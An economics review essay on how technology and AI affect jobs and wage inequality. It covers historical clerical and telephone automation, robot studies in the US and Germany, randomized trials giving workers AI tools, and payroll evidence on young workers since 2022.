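Around 1900 an ordinary office worker earned far more than a factory worker. By the 1920s much of that advantage had gone, even though the number of clerical jobs had grown. Machines had taken over the neat handwriting and quick arithmetic that used to set clerks apart, and high schools were turning out many more people who could do the remaining work. Autor and Thompson's theory of expertise predicts such a loss when machines take over the harder tasks in a job, and they expect the same for junior programmers.

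### Schooling, unions and war

The shrinking advantage of office workers was part of a wider fall in American wage inequality. The economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz explain it in *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008). Technology keeps raising the demand for educated workers, and schools keep raising the supply. The pay gap between more and less educated workers changes according to which one grows faster:

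growth of the pay gap = (growth of relative demand − growth of relative supply) / σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between college-educated and other workers, which Goldin and Katz put at about 1.6. Between 1915 and 1940, the relative supply of college-educated workers grew by about 3.2% a year and relative demand for them by about 2.3%. The pay gap therefore shrank by a little over half a per cent a year, or roughly 13% over the period. The change in high-school education was even larger, as the share of 18-year-olds who finished high school rose from 9% in 1910 to about half in 1940.

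Goldin and Katz infer the demand figure by finding the value that makes the formula match actual wages, so a fall in the wage gap that had some other cause would appear as slow growth in demand.

Schooling was not the only reason inequality fell. Tax records analysed by Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez show that the richest tenth of Americans received about 45% of income until 1940 and only about a third by 1944. Schools cannot change a workforce in four years, but during the war the government controlled wages and allowed larger raises for the low-paid, and the top rate of income tax reached 94%. Union membership also rose, from about one in eight non-farm workers in 1935 to more than one in three in 1945. Goldin and Katz accept that wartime policy mattered. Schooling better explains why the pay gap narrowed before 1940, when unions were mostly weak, while policy better explains the sudden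 fall in top incomes.

More education worked as a remedy in this period because demand for educated workers kept growing. People who want to answer AI with more education often cite this history. If AI instead made that demand fall by 1% a year while supply still grew by 1%, the pay gap would, by the formula, shrink by about 1.2% a year. Wage inequality would fall because a degree would be worth less, and every extra graduate would lower a degree's value further.

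### When the machine can do the new work too

Work and wages eventually recovered in both Britain and America, but mostly for people other than those the machines had displaced. A weaver who was 25 in 1806 was almost 60 when real wages began to grow steadily. Telephone operators' losses lasted at least a decade, while women a few years younger chose other jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross expected most automation today to take longer than a city's switch to dialling, which would give young people time to choose other work. The change Amodei forecasts would leave them very little time and affect a far larger share of the workforce than telephone operators ever made up.

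The strongest reason to doubt that AI will follow the old pattern is that it may also do the jobs displaced workers would move into. Automatic dialling could connect a call but couldn't take dictation, so someone who would have become a telephone operator could become a secretary instead. An AI system that answers customers' calls can also take the notes, write the letters and keep the accounts, in every industry at once. If a doctor thinks of a new use for a stenographer, AI may do that work from the first day. People who warn of this often cite horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960, because tractors and lorries took over their work and nobody invented enough new work for them.

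Besides Autor and Thompson's point that nobody foresees new tasks, the history of the telephone offers two concrete replies to fears of AI displacement. AT&T took most of a century to automate even one narrow task, because so much else depended on it. And more of the young women who might have become operators went into restaurants than into offices, doing work that required someone to be there in person, which language models cannot do. This second reply is more reassuring about jobs than about living standards, though, since waiting tables paid less than operating a switchboard, and a displaced lawyer could lose much more income.

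## Studies of computers and robots since 1980

Economists have much better records of the workers whom machines displaced after 1980 than of weavers and telephone operators. They can follow millions of people through social security files and compare towns, industries and countries. But in the same decades, American unions shrank, Congress let inflation erode the minimum wage, and imports from China closed factories, often in places that were also buying machines. Most of the dispute is about how much of the rise in inequality came from machines and how much from each of these other changes.

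### Routine work and the shrinking middle

In the 1990s most economists thought the pay gap between graduates and other workers was widening because computers raised the demand for educated workers, an explanation known as skill-biased technological change. Goldin and Katz argue that the gap widened because demand for graduates kept growing after 1980 while growth in their supply slowed.

David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, started from the fact that computers follow explicit rules. Programmers could write rules for bookkeeping or repetitive assembly, but at the time they could not write them for persuading a client or cleaning a hotel room. Using official job descriptions from 1960 to 1998, the three economists found that the industries that adopted computers fastest also moved fastest from routine work to problem-solving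 and communication. They estimated that this shift explains 60% of the growth in relative demand for graduates between 1970 and 1998.

Routine jobs were mostly in the middle of the pay scale, so the theory predicts job polarisation, in which employment grows at the top and bottom and shrinks in between. Autor later calculated that four middle-paid occupational groups (sales, office support, craft and repair, and machine operation) accounted for 60% of American workers in 1979 and 46% in 2012. Sales and office support are white-collar work, so computers were displacing office workers long before language models existed.

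The theory explains changes in jobs better than changes in wages. In *Skill-Replacing Technology and Bottom-Half Inequality*, Danieli (2026) lists three wage trends that the theory cannot explain. First, routine workers are spread across the bottom half of the wage scale, but only wages near the middle fell. Second, those wages stopped falling while the technology kept improving. Third, the average pay of routine workers hardly fell.

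Danieli argues that machines replaced the skill in routine work rather than the workers. Suppose a print shop employs one expert typesetter at $25 an hour and four beginners at $15, and new software lets anyone set type well, so all five now earn $16. The expert's pay falls 36%, but the shop's average falls only 6%. Pay then stops falling because the expert has no premium left to lose. Autor and Thompson's inventory clerks, whose pay fell while their numbers nearly tripled, seem to fit this account.

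### The 50–70% estimate

*Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2022) contains the best-known estimate of how much automation widened pay gaps. Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by characteristics such as education, age and sex, and scored each group by how much of its work machines had taken over since 1980.

The score for each industry is the product of three numbers: the fall in the industry's labour share, the share of the group's pay that comes from the industry, and the group's likelihood of doing routine work there relative to the industry average. If the labour share in car-making falls by 30%, a group that earns a fifth of its pay there and is twice as likely as the average car worker to do routine work scores 0.2 × 2 × 0.3, or 12%. A group that earns 2% of its pay there and is half as likely to do routine work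 scores 0.3%.

Pay in groups with high scores fell behind pay in other groups. The scores account for 50% to 70% of the change in pay gaps between groups from 1980 to 2016. The relationship holds when Acemoglu and Restrepo adjust for falling union membership and companies' growing market power. They also calculate that automation raised productivity only modestly, as they would expect of "so-so" machines.

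The estimate covers only the gaps between groups. A teacher and a fund manager of the same age, sex and education are in the same group, so the score cannot explain why one earns ten times as much as the other. That matters because inequality among graduates has grown more than the gap between graduates and everyone else, according to *Automation Is Not to Blame for the Growth of Income Inequality* (2021) by ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally favours new technology.

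Using the labour share is a harder problem. An industry's labour share can fall because firms bought machines, but also because a union collapsed or a few firms came to dominate and raised their prices. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore repeated the analysis using only the part of the fall predicted by purchases of robots, specialised machinery and software, and got similar results. Even so, the economist Patrick Kline thought the finding would reopen the old debate over technology and institutions, according to the robotics site Robohub.

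### Unions, minimum wages and market power

In *Don't Blame the Robots*, Mishel, Shierholz and Schmitt (2013) set out the main case against technology as the explanation for rising inequality. Middle-paid occupations have been shrinking since the 1950s, including in decades when pay gaps were stable, and most of the later growth in inequality was between people in the same occupation. ITIF, citing the Economic Policy Institute, adds that the pay gap between the median worker and one at the 10th percentile was flat or falling for 30 years after 1987. This is strong evidence against simple skill-biased change, which should have widened that gap, but weaker evidence against polarisation, which predicts that the middle will lose ground.

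Critics offer other explanations, starting with unions and the minimum wage. In *Unions, Norms, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2011), Bruce Western and Jake Rosenfeld attributed a fifth to a third of the growth in inequality between 1973 and 2007 to the decline of unions. Over that period, union membership among men in the private sector fell from 34% to 8%. Congress also left the federal minimum wage at $3.35 from 1981 to 1990, while inflation cut its purchasing power by almost 30%.

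Adding these percentages to Acemoglu and Restrepo's would be a mistake, because researchers can attribute the same lost pay to either automation or the decline of unions. A plant with high union wages has more reason to automate, and automation then reduces union membership.

Employers' market power is another possible explanation. Economics Observatory, a British site where economists explain research, cites an estimate that US firms' mark-ups over marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit) rose from 18% in 1980 to 67% in 2014. If that cost consisted entirely of wages, labour's share of the price would have fallen from 85% to 60% even if firms had installed no new machines. The actual labour share fell much less, so part of the higher mark-up probably pays for research, marketing and other overheads. Pay also depends on which firm a person works for. *Skill-Biased Technological Change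 Across Firms* (Wong, Goraya and Akerman, 2026) found that large firms in Sweden hired more graduates between 1997 and 2018 and paid them a growing premium.

Comparisons between countries seem to favour institutions as the explanation for rising inequality. Rich countries adopted much the same technology, yet inequality rose by very different amounts, which *Examining the correlation of the level of wage inequality* (2020) attributes to differences in unions, minimum wages and collective bargaining. But the countries also differed in how much equipment they bought and how many people they educated. When Taniguchi and Yamada (2019) accounted for these differences in *ICT Capital-Skill Complementarity and Wage Inequality*, they could explain most of the change in graduates' pay advantage in the majority of OECD countries.

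Evidence on the labour share is similarly mixed. Autor and Kausik report that it fell from 67.8% to 58.4% in the United States between 1987 and 2019, but rose slightly in the eleven other countries they studied between 1995 and 2021. Computers alone can't explain that difference. Some of the American fall also comes from the way the share is measured. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin (2013), in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, traced about a third of the fall to the way statisticians divide self-employed people's income into pay and profit. Counting software as investment also lowers the measured share. Suppose a firm pays $60 in wages out of $100 of value added, after deducting $5 for software. If statisticians stop deducting the software, value added becomes $105 and the labour share drops from 60% to 57%, although nothing has changed at the firm.

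Critics also ask how technology could have transformed wages when productivity grew so slowly. Jackson and Kanik (2019) offer an answer in *How Automation that Substitutes for Labor Affects Production Networks*. In their model, as in their later model of AI, replaceable workers fall behind everyone else before output grows much. This happens even in firms that never buy the machines, because displaced workers look for jobs there. How much growth follows depends on where those workers end up. Pay gaps can therefore widen a lot without a large rise in what graduates produce.

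### Robots in American towns

Robots allow a cleaner test, because a few industries use most of them. Carmakers alone had 39% of the world's industrial robots in the mid-2010s. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared American commuting zones, the areas within which people live and work, according to the industries each had before robots spread:

exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × new robots per thousand workers in that industry nationwide)

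If carmakers add 100 robots per thousand workers, a town with 40% of its jobs in car plants has an exposure of 40, and a town with 2% has an exposure of 2.

An American industry might buy robots because it is struggling, in which case it would have lost jobs anyway. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe to predict their spread in the United States. Better robots encourage manufacturers on both continents to buy them, while a purely American problem should not affect European orders. The method fails if something else, most obviously Chinese competition, hit the same industries on both continents. In their 2017 working paper, the results held after they adjusted for imports from China and Mexico, offshoring and office software. The areas more exposed to robots had also not been declining before 1990.

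One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. MIT Sloan reports that each additional robot eliminated about six jobs in its own area, but Robohub's *How many jobs do robots really replace?* gives a national loss of only 3.3. The national loss is smaller because of trade between areas. For example, robots in Michigan make cars cheaper in Arizona, and Arizonans spend the savings, which supports other jobs. Comparing areas misses any benefit that reaches all of them, so the national figure has to come from a model of that trade.

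The United States added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. In a workforce of roughly 140 million, that meant about 140,000 robots and the loss of about 460,000 jobs, or a third of 1% of employment. The loss was small nationally but heavy in towns that built cars.

### Germany and other countries

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied the same method to Germany, which uses more robots per worker than the United States. In Robohub's *Estimating the impact of robots on productivity and employment*, Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels describe their comparison of industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007.

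| Study | What it compares | Effect on total employment | Who lost most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu and Restrepo | 722 US commuting zones | 3.3 fewer jobs per robot | Factory workers without degrees |
| Dauth and colleagues | 402 German districts | None detectable | Young people who would have entered factories |
| Graetz and Michaels | Industries in 17 countries | None detectable | Low-skilled workers |

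Dauth and colleagues estimate that each robot in Germany eliminated 1.7 factory jobs, while other local employers added about 2.0, mostly firms that sell services such as IT, cleaning and security to other businesses. Both estimates have wide margins of error, and by the stricter of the two methods used to calculate those margins, neither is clearly different from zero. But the estimated effect on total employment is close to zero in every version of the analysis.

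Institutions seem to explain part of the contrast with the United States. Robots' effect on factory employment was about three times as large in German regions with below-median union membership as in more unionised ones. In the more unionised regions, robots increased the retention of existing workers at their plants by twice as much. Works councils, through which German employees take part in company decisions, can negotiate concessions to avoid layoffs. But unionised regions may differ in other ways, and the estimates are so imprecise that the differences between them could be due to chance.

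Exports are another possible reason. The new service jobs appeared mainly where carmakers were adding robots. Germany sells many of its cars abroad, so cheaper production could bring in foreign customers and create work for local suppliers. Germany's success may owe as much to those customers as to its unions. A country whose foreign clients replace its office workers with AI would lose foreign customers instead.

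Graetz and Michaels found that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to productivity growth, or around 5% over the period studied, and lowered prices. The gains shrank as the number of robots grew. Low-skilled workers' hours fell, while graduates' employment did not change noticeably. Computers, by contrast, had mostly hurt middle-skilled workers, so who loses depends on which tasks a machine can do.

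### What happened to people who lost their jobs

Even where total employment holds up, the earnings of people who lose their jobs often don't recover. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan followed long-serving employees in Pennsylvania who lost jobs at struggling firms, many in the early 1980s. These workers' earnings began to fall about three years before they left. Several years afterwards they were still earning about 25% less than they would have if they had kept their jobs, and even those who found work at similar firms had large losses.

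Workers lose more earnings when they are laid off in a weak economy. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, estimated that American men who lost jobs in mass layoffs lost the equivalent of 1.4 years' earnings over their careers if unemployment was below 6% at the time, and 2.8 years' if it was above 8%. The 10% to 20% unemployment that Amodei forecasts would be worse than nearly all the conditions they studied.

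The people in these studies lost their jobs for many reasons. To isolate the effect of technology, J. Carter Braxton and Bledi Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, used online job advertisements to measure how much the skills required in each occupation had changed. They attribute 45% of the average fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. New jobs in workers' old occupations require skills they lack, so they move to occupations where their existing skills are still useful but pay less.

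Automation harms workers less when it happens one firm at a time. *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, by James Bessen, Maarten Goos, Anna Salomons and Wiljan van den Berge, compared Dutch firms that made a large investment in automation between 2000 and 2016 with firms that did so later. Over five years, existing employees lost a total of just under 10% of one year's pay, mainly because more of them left and spent time without work. Their daily wages hardly changed. Benefits replaced only part of the loss, and older and longer-serving employees lost more.

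German factory workers fared better still. Dauth and colleagues followed 720,000 of them for 20 years. Workers in industries that added many robots stayed with their original employer about 170 days longer than workers in industries that added few, and spent around 60% of that extra time in a different occupation. Their total earnings over the 20 years were lower by about 9% of one year's pay, but the difference was not statistically significant.

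Dauth and colleagues conclude that workers who stayed at their plant gained from robots and those who had to leave lost, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Workers exposed to robots earned 43% of a year's pay more at their original plant and 52% of a year's pay less elsewhere, but they also spent less time elsewhere. At average daily pay, that difference in days worked accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the lower earnings elsewhere. Most of the pattern therefore reflects workers staying at their plant, and it reveals little about how much those who left were earning.

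### From factories to offices

For most of this period computers raised graduates' pay relative to everyone else's, but AI may do the opposite. Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026), in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, found that companies need educated workers when a technology is new and fewer of them as it ages. Companies created new technologies faster from the 1970s until the pace slowed in the 2000s. In the paper's model, this faster pace raises graduates' pay advantage by 32%, and the advantage starts to shrink in the 2010s, before ChatGPT existed. AI could widen the advantage again, because somebody has to work out how to use it. But if AI can do that work too, new technologies could stop raising graduates' relative pay.

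Losses may again concentrate in particular places, though probably different ones. The German districts most exposed to robots were Wolfsburg, Dingolfing-Landau and Ingolstadt, where Volkswagen, BMW and Audi build cars. Office work is concentrated in big cities, and Hassan and colleagues find that most of the growth in graduates' pay advantage happened there. A laid-off analyst in London has many more possible employers nearby than a welder in Wolfsburg, but this won't help much if those employers are all automating analysis.

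Young people may bear much of the adjustment to AI, as they did to robots in Germany. More than half of the factory jobs displaced by robots there were jobs that young people would otherwise have been hired to do. They went into services instead, and more of them went to university. It is less clear that a degree would protect them from AI. German manufacturers could also move welders to other jobs in the same plant because robots could not do those jobs. An insurer whose AI drafts letters, checks claims and answers calls has fewer other jobs for its clerks.

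The methods used to study robots may not work for AI. Those studies compared areas that got many robots with areas that got few. If AI reaches every office within a few years, researchers will have to compare occupations instead, and the less exposed occupations will also be affected as displaced office workers compete for jobs in them.

Losses to individual workers are the part of this history most likely to repeat, and a rising average can hide them, as it did in the task model's worked example. If real pay generally grew 1% a year but displaced workers lost 25%, as they did in Pennsylvania, they would still earn about 17% less after a decade than at the start.

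## Experiments that give workers AI

AI tools are cheap enough that researchers can give them to a randomly chosen half of a group of office workers and compare the two halves. With robots, economists had to infer the effects by comparing towns and industries that bought more of them with those that bought fewer. In most of the AI trials the weakest performers gained the most, and Barr, among others, has cited this result as a reason AI might narrow inequality. The trials are good evidence of what people can produce in a given job, but hardly any of them measure pay.

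### Writing and customer service

*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment from early 2023 with 453 marketers, managers, consultants and other professionals with degrees. Each did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, half signed up for ChatGPT, which they could use on the second. Experienced people from the same occupations then graded the work from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used AI.

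The ChatGPT group took about 40% less time (17 minutes on average instead of 27) and earned grades about 18% higher. Those with low grades on the first task improved by one to two points, while those with high grades kept them and finished about ten minutes sooner. The correlation between a person's first and second grades was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it.

This doesn't mean that weak writers learned to write, because two people who submit ChatGPT's text will get similar grades whatever their own ability. A third of the group handed in ChatGPT's text unedited, and most of the others changed very little. On average their grades were no higher than those for raw ChatGPT output. The tasks also suited ChatGPT, because they required no knowledge of a particular company and little factual precision.

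*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer support staff at a large software firm and its subcontractors. The firm introduced an AI that suggested replies during chats, leaving staff to decide what to send. Staff got the AI at different times, so the study could compare those who had it with those still waiting. Staff with the AI resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the less skilled resolved 30% more. People with two months' experience did as well with the AI as people with more than six months did without it.

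The most skilled staff hardly got faster, and the quality of their chats slipped slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the AI learned the habits of the best staff from past conversations and passed them on. Some of these habits lasted, since people who had used the AI stayed faster than before even when it was down.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, in which Alibaba gave a similar assistant to a random half of 5,940 staff supporting Chinese online shoppers, all with less than a year in the job, for four weeks in early 2024. Staff with access took 7.9% less time to identify a customer's problem and got slightly better ratings, but just as many customers came back with the same problem within three days. The weakest staff gained the most, while the top fifth got lower ratings and more returning customers, so the gap narrowed partly because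 the best staff got worse. This was apparently because they handled several chats at once and the AI made them leave each customer waiting longer.

Employers hire people of roughly similar ability, so trials inside a firm miss most of the differences between people in the wider economy. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, avoided this problem by recruiting 1,174 Argentinians aged 25 to 45 online. Some had gone no further than high school or had completed less than half of a further qualification, while the others had completed more than half of one. Each had to reply to an email from an imaginary boss by diagnosing a business's problems.

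Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated group (a standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread). With an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the gap was 0.14, about three-quarters smaller. Everyone then answered further questions without AI. The less educated people who had used the assistant did a little better than the less educated people who had not, but they scored 0.20 standard deviations below the more educated people who had used it.

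### Where stronger workers gained more

AI can also mislead people, and it does not always help weaker workers most. The economist Alex Imas's running review of this research, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, summarises a trial of GPT-4 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks within the AI's abilities, consultants who used it produced work about 40% better, though here the weaker half did improve far more than the stronger half. On a task beyond its abilities, those with AI did 19 percentage points worse than those without, seemingly because they trusted a wrong answer that was confidently worded.

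*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) tested AI advice on 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Half could consult a GPT-4 adviser over WhatsApp, and the other half got a standard business guide. The researchers detected no average effect on revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing better than the median gained about 15%, and the rest lost about 8%.

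Stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and received similar advice. The weaker ones tended to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices and advertising more, while the stronger ones picked out ideas that fitted their business, such as a new detergent for a car wash or another power source for blackouts. Noy and Zhang's writers could hand in the AI's answer as finished work, but the Kenyan owners had to judge which of about two dozen suggestions to act on. The Kenyan trial also measured what people earned, which is unusual.

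Judgement also seems to matter when people study. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, had people teach themselves a technical subject with or without a language model. Skill at questioning the AI and checking its answers predicted who gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People who lacked that skill gained little or did worse. The results became less unequal when the researchers added concept maps to guide the work.

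Studies of programmers conflict. In field experiments with nearly 5,000 developers, described both by Imas and by Cruces and colleagues, an AI coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with larger gains for juniors. At Google, by contrast, more experienced developers saved more time with AI. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer with AI on projects they knew well, but believed it had made them 20% faster.

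### Why a gap can narrow and then widen

Benzell and Myers (2025), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, listed ten trials and natural experiments. AI narrowed the gap in output between workers in seven of them and widened it in three. They explain the difference by which skills go together in the same person and how good the AI is compared with each worker.

Suppose a job consists of drafting and judgement, and

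output = √(drafting skill × judgement skill)

One worker scores 4 at both drafting and judging, and another scores 9 at both. AI can draft but not judge, and each worker uses it once it drafts better than they do.

| AI's drafting skill | Weaker worker's output | Stronger worker's output | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 16 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| 36 | 12 | 18 | 6 |

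At first the AI helps only the weaker worker, so the difference in output shrinks. Once the AI drafts better than both workers, they differ only in judgement, and each further improvement in the AI adds more to the stronger worker's output. The difference ends up larger than it was without AI. If drafting is the stronger worker's weak point, that worker adopts the AI first and the difference grows from the start.

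Benzell and Myers measure inequality as a difference in output. The ratio of the two workers' outputs, which is a better guide to relative pay, falls from 2.25 to 1.5 and stays there. But if good drafting makes up for poor judgement less well than it does in the formula, the ratio also rises again as the AI improves.

The gap between the two workers' output closes completely when AI outperforms both of them at both tasks. Neither worker then adds anything to what the AI could produce alone, so we can't tell from their equal output whether anyone will pay them.

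### Agents that do the whole task

According to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), the earlier productivity studies all examined tools that complete text or answer questions. Researchers have tested agents much less so far.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. They randomly gave each student either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. Students who knew more about web development wrote more accurate code with the chatbot, but with the agent, novices' code was as accurate as experts'.

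Background knowledge became an advantage again when the researchers asked students about their own code. Students who had more of it understood their code better in both groups, but agent users understood theirs much less well than chatbot users did. Agent users also did little better than chatbot users when they had to extend the program without the agent, although they started from better code. Imas describes another trial with a similar result, in which 52 software engineers learned a new programming library. Those with AI help scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, and those without it scored 67%. A junior who relies on AI may match a senior colleague's output today but never acquire the skills that make the senior valuable.

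Evidence from real use also suggests that agents shift the advantage from coding skill to knowledge of the subject. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. Sessions passed Anthropic's strictest test of success 15% of the time when the user seemed new to the subject, and 28% to 33% of the time when the user had at least an intermediate grasp of it. Under this method, an accountant who knows exactly what a reconciliation must check counts as an expert even without knowing any programming language. Coding background mattered much less, since in sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

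These figures are weaker evidence than a trial's results, because Claude rated both the users' expertise and most of the outcomes, and Anthropic sells the product. If they are roughly right, agents narrow the gap between programmers and other professionals but leave the gap between people who understand a problem and those who don't. That fits Autor and Thompson's prediction that pay for entry-level coding will fall.

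Agents may also reach the strongest workers first. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers in early 2026 and estimated that those who took up the agents added about 24% more changes to the company's code than they would have otherwise. Engineers who already submitted the most code were the most likely to try an agent and to keep using it. Engineers were not randomly assigned agents, so some of the 24% may reflect who chose to use them.

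### From output to income

Trials give AI to everyone in the treatment group, but outside trials people with more education are far more likely to use it. Barr cites a Federal Reserve survey in which 43% of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10% of those with a high-school diploma or less. Even if AI helps weaker workers most when they use it, it may widen gaps if they seldom do.

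The price of the work can also change. Suppose two freelance writers sell product descriptions for $100 each. The weaker one writes 5 a week and the stronger one 10. With AI they write 10 and 12, so the weaker writer's output rises from half the stronger writer's to five-sixths of it. The table adds a business owner who earns $3,000 a week throughout, and shows the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, for the three.

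| | Before AI | With AI, price still $100 | With AI, price falls to $40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker writer | $500 | $1,000 | $400 |
| Stronger writer | $1,000 | $1,200 | $480 |
| Business owner | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.45 |

A trial would record the same convergence whether the price holds or falls. If the price holds, both writers gain and inequality falls. If it drops to $40, the writers earn almost the same as each other, but both are poorer than before and further behind the owner. The weaker writer gains if the price stays above $50, and the stronger one only if it stays above about $83.

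How far the price falls depends partly on demand. Noy and Zhang thought that customers might buy far more software if it became cheaper, but were less sure about advertising. The price also depends on how many people can now do the job, and more newcomers can do it when AI gives weak performers more help. Like Autor and Thompson, Noy and Zhang warn that wages could fall if people with only basic knowledge can do what used to take an expert.

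Employers may also need fewer people, as in Acemoglu's call-centre example. At the firm that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, a 15% gain in speed would remove about 130 jobs in every 1,000 if there were no extra problems to resolve. A study that followed only the remaining 870 people would show faster staff and smaller gaps between them, but would leave out the 130 who lost their whole income. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that fewer new staff quit once they had the AI, but had no data on wages, the firm's overall demand for labour or the skills of the people it hired. Trials also cannot detect whether a firm hires fewer young people, because they include only people who have the job.

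Even people who keep their jobs and produce more may not earn more. Most office workers are salaried, and Noy and Zhang note that employers pass on productivity gains only if workers have bargaining power or other firms compete for them. Imas summarises a study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI. In workplaces that provided chatbots and training, about a fifth of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Two years after ChatGPT's release, tax and employment records showed no effect on earnings, and the estimates ruled out a change of more than 2%.

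## Jobs, pay and income records since 2022

Payroll files, tax registers and household surveys include people whom trials miss, such as those who were never hired, and they now cover nearly four years since ChatGPT appeared. Office jobs as a whole have not disappeared in that time, but young people have found it harder to enter occupations where AI can do much of the work. Economists disagree about how much of that difficulty is due to AI.

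### Young workers on American payrolls

ADP runs the payroll for firms that employ more than 26 million Americans. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP's records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could speed up.

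Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6%. It grew by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there is no sign of mass displacement. The exception is workers aged 22 to 25, whose employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, which is the paper's headline figure. About half of that gap comes from the fall in employment and half from the missing growth.

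Experienced workers in the same occupations have no comparable shortfall. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups, so the missing jobs come to little more than 1% of all jobs at these firms. A loss of that size can be invisible in a national average and still affect the start of many careers.

The jobs are missing because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers left their jobs less often after 2022, and departures fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in barely exposed ones. If firms had been pushing young staff out, departures would have risen.

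Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of Claude use, which distinguish conversations where people hand a task to the AI from those where they work on it together. Employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by about 10% for each standard deviation increase in hand-over use in their occupation. The effect was under 4% for people in their late twenties and close to zero for people over 50. Collaborative use was not associated with such losses, and was associated with slightly higher employment for workers in their forties. A likely reason for the age difference is that language models are good at what textbooks teach, which is most of what new graduates bring to a job, and worse at what people learn on the job.

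The losses were also largest in the states where people use Claude most. That fits the AI explanation, but states with heavy AI use also tend to have large technology industries, which had problems of their own.

### Interest rates, remote work, education or AI

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Remote work made it harder to train beginners and easier to send their work abroad. Any of these could have hurt young office workers even without AI.

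The technology slump is the easiest to rule out as the only cause, because the shortfall hardly changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations. For the other explanations, they compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth and adjusted for each in turn:

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 | Distinguishable from zero? |
| --- | --- | --- |
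| None | 17.9 points | Yes |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points | Yes |
| Amount of remote work | 15.2 points | Yes |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points | Barely |
| All three | 8.0 points | No |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap, partly because the jobs most sensitive to them, such as construction, are ones that AI barely affects. But the measure of sensitivity relies on rate changes before 2020, which mainly affected industries that make goods, so it could easily miss what happened in 2022 to software firms that had relied on cheap funding. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked, which is better evidence that interest rates did not cause it.

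The economists Lambert and Schindler used online career profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounts for much more of the decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could on payroll data and still found an effect of AI exposure, so the disagreement seems to come from the different data.

Education is the main difficulty, because adjusting for it halves the gap. In a second sample, of firms observed since 2021, the adjustment cuts the gap from 19 points to 6, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If some occupations employ many graduates because the work relies on textbook knowledge, adjusting for degrees removes part of the effect of AI, and the larger estimate is closer to the truth. If graduates who studied through the pandemic are less well prepared, or employers lost interest in graduates for some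 other reason unrelated to AI, the smaller estimate is closer. Poorly prepared graduates cannot be the full explanation, because exposed occupations where few people have degrees also lost young workers.

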